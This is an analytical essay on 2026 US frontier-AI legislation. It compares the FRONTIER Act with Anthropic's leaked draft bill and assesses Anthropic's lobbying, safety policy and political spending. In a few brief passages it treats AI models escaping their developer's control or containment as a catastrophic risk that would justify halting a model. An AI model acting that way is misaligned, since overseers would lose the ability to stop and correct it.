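The July text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. States could argue that the word "new" spares their existing laws. But the act also forbids them to enforce such obligations, and Shakeel Hashim, who covers AI policy for the publication Transformer, reads it as overriding SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could also no longer require approval before a model's release.

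They would keep laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could still have sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. They would also keep laws protecting children and most rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' incident reports and could enforce many of the federal duties themselves. This role would be more than token because the federal fines accumulate daily, unlike those under SB 53.

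The timing is a serious flaw, however. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but companies would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The public might wait eighteen months or more for the most important part of the replacement, the licensed evaluators. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and must then license an evaluator, and the largest developers have another year after that to hire one.

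Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues' December comparison, her new version would no longer override stronger state laws, and the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would not either. Trahan's bill would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. That omission matters less because the bill leaves states free to set such standards themselves.

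### What Anthropic's draft would have done

Anthropic confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating the draft, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, last edited on September 29, that never mentions Anthropic. The findings section was empty, many fines and deadlines were still blank or in brackets, and the bill had no final title.

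Under the draft, the Commerce Department would oversee companies, and evaluators would register with the department. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The table compares the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
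| Evaluators | Need a licence, and Commerce must approve their methods | Register and certify themselves |
| Evaluations | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| If the evaluator finds an imminent danger | It tells Commerce within 72 hours | It tells Commerce within 72 hours |
| Harm that justifies stopping a model | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
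| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce petitions it |
| Length of the first order | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Deference to Commerce | A court upholds a final order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful | None |
| Can officials update the standards? | Yes, for safety frameworks and evaluators | No |
| State rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |

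Anthropic's draft set lower thresholds for regulating companies. Its computing threshold was a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and its revenue threshold was $500 million. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed evaluator only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so a mid-sized lab could have needed an evaluator under Anthropic's draft but only a compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act.

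But the draft listed fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. A court could have stopped a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### One dangerous model under both bills

Suppose a very large developer sells a model to millions of people, and its evaluator concludes that the model would help an amateur make a deadly pathogen. Under either bill, the evaluator must warn the Commerce Department within three days, even if the developer disagrees.

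Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could serve an order on day 4, and the company would have to withdraw the model immediately. Each day it disobeyed could cost it $10 million, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison. The company would have until day 14 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the Secretary issued a final order on day 44, the model could stay off the market until day 134, and longer if the Secretary renewed the order.

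Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale while Commerce prepared its petition. The department would have to make a detailed case of its own rather than just forward the evaluator's report. If this took ten days and the judge needed another week, people could keep using the model until day 20. The court would then suspend it for 45 days. If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, Commerce would probably lose, because it was asking for the order. The same evidence would probably sustain an order under the FRONTIER Act.

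Suppose instead that the model is safe and the Secretary wants to punish the company for criticising the President. Under Anthropic's draft, the Secretary would have to persuade a judge before the company lost any customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could lose its revenue from the model for weeks. It would have to take its complaint to the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary appointed, and no court could intervene before a final order unless the company raised a constitutional claim. A company that earned $50 billion a year from the model would lose about $6 billion in 45 days.

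### The reaction to the draft

Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Alex Bores, whose RAISE Act the draft would have overridden, also criticized it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

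The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected to the self-certification. He expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had itself warned of evaluator shopping in its June framework.

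Calvin's main complaint was that the draft required the court to consider the harm that stopping the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would have to consider that danger anyway to decide whether the risk was catastrophic and imminent. But once Commerce had proved a risk of mass death, it is hard to see why the developer's lost sales should count against stopping the model.

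Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim explains that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, barred state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. California later sued OpenAI and is asking a state court for an injunction. If Anthropic's draft had been law, OpenAI could have argued that the court had no power to grant an injunction that amounted to suspending a model.

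The draft also stopped other federal officials from suspending models. The FRONTIER Act does much the same, so this part of the complaint also applies to the bill the critics preferred. Unlike the draft, however, the FRONTIER Act replaces the powers it removes with one that lets the Secretary act quickly.

Hashim considered it indefensible that only Congress could strengthen the rules, given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to advance. Nat Purser of the AI auditing institute AVERI said that anyone overriding state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Americans for Responsible Innovation had made the same objection in 2025 to adopting SB 53 as a national standard.

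Hashim did prefer some of the draft's provisions to the FRONTIER Act's, namely its rules on company security and its handling of automated AI research and models that escape containment. These provisions matter a good deal after the summer's attacks. But a bill could combine them with licensed evaluators and a faster way of stopping a model, so they don't explain why Anthropic needed the weaker provisions.

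### Anthropic's replies

When the draft leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the company's June framework. "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," the spokesperson said, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a fuller answer that weekend.

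Cimino partly accepted the criticism of preemption, conceding that the wording was "not precise enough". He wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft preserved state laws on children and whistleblowers, and state common law on liability. He wrote that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. But he added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

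His account of Anthropic's past position is too generous. In 2025 Amodei would have accepted a federal law that required only disclosure. Anthropic's demand for a "rigorous" federal law, reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026), dates from June 2026. The leaked draft did not meet that standard, because it would have replaced Illinois's audits with evaluations by firms that certified themselves and prevented any state from doing better.

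Cimino defended the court procedure, saying Anthropic wanted judges to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces and chemicals, but also wanted protection against abuse of a very substantial power. He agreed that the legal standard must not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an AI system may be irreversible. He also pointed out that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

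Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion from Californian law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz agreed with critics that the figures were too high. He called them a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. He thought that the balance of power had since changed and that there were now real examples to consider, such as the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so the criticism applies to both bills. The requirement of imminence may be the bigger obstacle. In September, Amodei warned of a swarm attack that he thought possible within six to twelve months, and a judge could reasonably have found that it was not yet imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have given no weight to Commerce's opinion.

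Amodei went further than Cimino in a long statement on X in early December, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published in translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He wrote that the preemption language had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged its proposals as what looked like a complete bill. He took responsibility for both mistakes. He said he had not read the draft because it was never part of a serious push to pass a law, whereas he had spent weeks studying the text of SB 1047.

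He said that congressional offices had asked for the June framework in legislative language, and that his policy team supplied it as one piece of a much longer process. The blanks in the document support this account, but the spokesperson's statement does not, because it called the draft's contents policies that Congress should act on. The draft also departed from the framework, which would have let an agency act when an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even if the danger was not imminent, and would have protected state laws from a weaker federal law.

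A chief executive could plausibly leave a working draft to his staff, but this draft would have overridden the main frontier AI laws of three states, and congressional staff had reason to treat it as Anthropic's considered view. They might have continued to do so if it had not leaked.

Cimino had promised new wording on preemption. Seven weeks later, Amodei was not sure Anthropic would draft more legislation and thought an informal framework might be more useful to members of Congress. He said Anthropic would judge bills by the five principles in his November essay on pacing, and that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states.

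### The June directive and the role of the courts

Anthropic had good reason to fear the executive branch. The government had blacklisted it in 2026 over the limits it set on military use of its models. In June a government directive restricted foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Amodei believes some parts of the government have been hostile to Anthropic partly because it lobbied for regulation. Hashim, too, saw the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch.

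These events support Anthropic's case for a judge. A Secretary who can shut down a company's main product without going to court may never need to, because the threat alone could make the company drop a lawsuit or change a policy. Courts can't easily review a threat, but it would be much less frightening if the Secretary had to convince a judge first. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, also takes this danger seriously.

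But Mowshowitz draws another lesson from the June directive, which is that the government could already restrict a model and argue about it later, without any procedure designed for the purpose. He thinks this improvised use of power permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. A formal procedure would at least require stated reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal. The FRONTIER Act includes all three and would require the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days.

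Anthropic's draft might not have protected the company from another such directive. Cimino said it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. An administration could use those to restrict foreign access to a model without petitioning the court. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, since its ban on other routes applies only when the stated reason is an imminent catastrophic risk.

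Amodei also argues, more surprisingly, that courts may make regulation stricter. He says that agencies with unlimited discretion over releases don't have to follow a rigorous process and may become lax about what they approve, whereas agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be more careful. This is plausible for a regulator that has to approve every product, but less convincing for an emergency power that officials would rarely use. If officials have to prepare a court case against a company with excellent lawyers to stop a model, the easiest course is to do nothing, and nobody reviews that decision.

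Congress could address most of Anthropic's concern without making the public wait for a trial. The Secretary's order could take effect immediately but lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge confirmed it. In the example of the vindictive Secretary, the company would lose about $1 billion instead of $6 billion, and the pathogen model would still be off the market on day 4. Mowshowitz prefers a similar approach, in which the government acts first and then allows a quick challenge in court. The judge would still need to know how much weight to give the government's experts, and a rule of no deference would be a poor choice when the evidence is technical and partly secret.

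The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both date from a Republican-controlled Congress. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that any bill not passed by early January will lapse, and that Democrats will then take over both chambers. The change weakens Cimino's case for accommodating members who want a safety law to limit regulation, but doesn't eliminate it, because President Trump could veto a bill that leaves state AI laws in place, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

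## Whether Anthropic's lobbying fits its stated mission

Anthropic has long told people worried about AI that a safety-minded company at the frontier gains access to policymakers in Washington and can argue for adequate rules. After the draft bill leaked, Hashim wrote that it made this argument "ring hollow". Others in the safety community had reached the same view earlier. Allies of President Trump, by contrast, accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation.

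### The argument from influence

Anthropic's founders expected somebody to build powerful AI whether or not they took part. They argued that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some dangers and safety methods appear only in large models. A company that builds such models also gains influence. Competitors may copy its practices, and officials listen to it because it knows the technology. When other companies call a rule unworkable, it can say it could comply, as Anthropic did about SB 1047 in August 2024.

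The drawback is that another strong competitor speeds up the race. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 10. If Anthropic closed, the world would be safer unless the risk from its competitors then rose above 11 points. So Anthropic makes the world safer only if its research, example and lobbying reduce the risk from its competitors by more than 1 point, after subtracting whatever it adds by making them hurry. Although nobody can measure this effect, it is possible to check whether Anthropic has gained influence over legislation and what it has asked for.

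Anthropic has influence with legislators. California rewrote parts of SB 1047 at the company's request, and a Massachusetts amendment closely follows Anthropic's June 2026 framework. The company has had much less success with the Trump administration, which blacklisted it. The dispute is mostly about how Anthropic has used its influence.

### Samin's case against the company

In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long condemnation of Anthropic, addressed largely to its staff. He argued that nobody should trust the company unless it changes how it governs itself.

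Samin also charges that Anthropic's lobbying doesn't match its warnings. In March 2023 the company wrote that it should act as if AI might prove extremely hard to control until it had good evidence to the contrary, and that it would sound the alarm if the worst case turned out to be true. Samin found no explanation of how Anthropic would decide when to do that. He thought a company that believed its own statement would want strong laws early, yet in 2024 Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm occurred, and in 2025 it asked for little more than disclosure.

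Samin also says that unnamed European policymakers and nonprofit staff heard Anthropic's representatives argue in private against making safety frameworks compulsory, and that Jack Clark privately urged Representative Obernolte in December 2024 to support a federal law overriding state AI laws. Outsiders can't verify either claim. Anthropic had publicly described a federal law that could preempt the states as the ideal two months before the alleged conversation with Obernolte, so that claim would not show that its private lobbying contradicted its public position. The European claim would be more damaging if true, because Amodei had told the 2023 summit that frameworks like Anthropic's should lead to regulation.

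Another charge is that investors influence what Anthropic asks for. Amodei acknowledged in 2025, when the company was considering money from Gulf states, that the hope of future investment can give investors "some soft power". Samin's example is SB 1047's requirement that operators of large computer clusters check their customers. The rule would have affected Anthropic little, but it applied to Amazon, a big investor in Anthropic and its cloud supplier. Anthropic's July 2024 letter did ask California to drop the checks, but Samin is inferring that it did so for Amazon's sake. California kept the checks.

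Anthropic answers worries about investors by pointing to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Samin doubts that the trust has much power. The agreement with investors isn't public, so he could not tell whether the trust's appointees could dismiss the chief executive. He also found little sign that one of them, Reed Hastings of Netflix, cares especially about catastrophic risk.

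Some of Samin's other evidence is weaker. Dustin Moskovitz and a former FTX executive left early talks believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors' best. In March 2024, Anthropic said its Claude 3 Opus model advanced the frontier. But Samin cites no written promise, and some employees remember holding back only as the company's strategy at the time. He also rarely distinguishes deception from a change of mind, or says which company would meet his standard. He concedes that other AI companies behaved worse over SB 1047.

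### What legislatures were willing to pass

CSIS found that modest state bills became law while the most demanding ones failed, which is Anthropic's best defence against the charge that it asks for weak rules. A company that had lobbied for licensing might have got nothing, while SB 53 at least gave California incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

However, this doesn't explain everything Anthropic left out. CSIS compared nine frameworks and counted Anthropic's July 2025 outline among the two lightest, along with the voluntary promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic's was also the only one without security measures, which CSIS found surprising. SB 53, which California enacted less than three months later, does cover security, so Anthropic had requested less than a legislature was ready to pass.

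The strongest bills also came closer to becoming law than the CSIS finding suggests. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the original RAISE Act, but governors stopped both after companies had lobbied against them. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047, and Clark had criticised RAISE. What AI companies say affects what is politically possible, so Anthropic can't treat it as a fixed limit on what it asks for.

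Critics also fear that a moderate proposal from a company known for safety makes stronger ones look extreme. Mowshowitz called it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer its draft bill as a "template or anchor" as late as September 2026. He thought Anthropic should open by asking for more than the minimum, because legislators usually weaken what they are given. Hashim worried that the draft could forestall stronger regulation just when Congress seemed open to it.

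The best evidence for this fear comes from New York. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act after it had passed, and the weaker SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed three months earlier, became the reasonable alternative to it. Anthropic's leaked draft doesn't seem to have had the same effect, since Trahan later removed the preemption of stronger state laws from her bill and other members of Congress proposed tougher bills.

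In Massachusetts, Anthropic proposed strengthening regulation and supported the stricter rules, which OpenAI and Google opposed. It had also opposed the Illinois liability shield that OpenAI backed. These positions are hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic always tries to weaken regulation.

### The third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company changed this commitment because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said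 this situation had not yet occurred but was likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now has a table with separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The columns differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic would consider the threshold for such AI crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if two years of progress happened in one and automation was a plausible cause. If models normally improved ninefold a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, the second condition would require an 81-fold improvement in one year.

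At that point, the policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own staff, including its chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. It therefore commits itself only to a programme of work, not to the level of safety it recommends for the industry. It would follow the recommendations if it were confident that the other relevant developers were doing so too.

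Critics say this weakens the case for basing law on voluntary frameworks. Amodei had presented the first version as a prototype for regulation, and SB 53 holds companies to whatever they promise in their own frameworks. Critics argue that if even Anthropic won't promise to keep risk at an acceptable level unless its competitors do the same, such a law will enforce only promises that don't put companies at a competitive disadvantage.

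Samin already distrusted the policy before version 3. He found that Anthropic had dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and had left this out of its list of changes. Anthropic also narrowed its commitment to protect model weights from its own employees a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These charges are among his most useful because readers can check them by comparing the published versions.

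But version 3 also supports the case for stricter law. If being careful alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, only a rule that binds all of them will work. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, described the same pressure in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), writing that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

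Anthropic says in the policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. The developer would have the burden of proof, but one argument could cover a whole class of models, so not every release would need approval. That is stricter than Anthropic's June framework and far stricter than its September draft bill, which put the burden on the government. Critics can therefore judge the September draft too weak by the standard Anthropic itself had recommended two months earlier. Amodei's November outline comes closer to that standard.

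### Anthropic's political money

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group led by Republican and Democratic strategists (Anthropic, 2026). The group supports transparency rules, chip export controls and targeted regulation of biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. A second gift in July brought the total to $40 million, and Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), was therefore misleading.

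However, the restriction matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's public education, the group can use more of its other donations for campaigns. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group has ties to two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift was just under a quarter of the total.

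Other money connected with Anthropic can go to campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) described a committee that uses employees' voluntary contributions to support candidates of both parties. In July, Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported a personal donation by Amodei.

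| Money in 2026 | Amount | Can it support candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Public First Action, February | $20 million | No |
| Employees to AnthroPAC, from April | Up to $5,000 each a year | Yes, directly |
| Amodei to a super PAC, reported in July | $1 million | Yes, through independent spending |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, July | $20 million | No |

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs on the other side, planned to spend $125 million to elect supporters of lighter regulation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI industry's super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

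Gage counted $44.4 million in spending by super PACs that favour AI safety or take a populist line against the industry, compared with $27.9 million by their opponents. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results, because Democrats did well generally and more voters named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living.

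The gifts are good evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, since $40 million is a lot to spend just to look supportive. They also make the leaked draft harder to defend, because Anthropic was paying a group to oppose the kind of preemption that its own staff wrote into the bill.

When it announced the second gift, Anthropic also called its June framework the strongest policy proposal "from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". This is false, because Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences for frontier developers in 2023, while in Anthropic's framework even the power to block a model is optional.

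### The charge of regulatory capture

The opposite criticism is that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to get rules that protect it from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he said was hurting start-ups.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends AI companies against the broader version of this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

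This makes a convincing case that the warnings are sincere. But a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedies that suit its business, so Anthropic's proposals are a better test of Sacks's charge. If Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, it would ask for rules that apply to them, but its 2025 outline and 2026 framework both exempt small companies. Replying to such suspicions in February, Anthropic said that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency duties should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

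A subtler version of the charge is that Anthropic lobbies for laws that require what it already does, which would burden it little and its large competitors more. The 2025 outline fits this charge, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and system cards. Export controls also place little burden on it. The June 2026 framework fits less well, since it would expose Anthropic to published outside criticism and perhaps to a ban on its models. The legal waiting period Amodei proposes is also several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Neither side's account explains Anthropic's whole record, though both fit its 2025 proposals better than those from 2026.

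### Whether safety researchers should stay

Some critics think the argument from influence has failed for every frontier company. In an open letter that Transformer published on October 8, Bengio (2026) advised researchers who put safety first to leave these companies. He had just briefed the UN Security Council on the year's AI incidents, and Altman and Amodei had given very similar speeches there. In his view, they and other AI executives had often described the danger without doing enough about it. He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

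Bengio conceded that there are reasons to stay, particularly access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also had an interest in the matter, because he was recruiting for LawZero, his Montreal nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. But his warning about what happens to people who stay is serious. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. If that is common, employees' worries won't change how a company behaves.

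Samin's own account of SB 1047 suggests that employees can change a company's lobbying. He says Anthropic's leaders at first told staff to avoid state legislation, and softened their opposition to the bill only after employees objected. If the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice, fewer people will be left to object to the next weak proposal. But people who leave can criticise the company more freely, although until 2024 some departing employees signed agreements not to disparage Anthropic or reveal that they had promised this. Anthropic has since said it will not enforce those agreements against people who raise safety concerns. Benton chose to join METR, where he can help judge AI companies' safety from outside.
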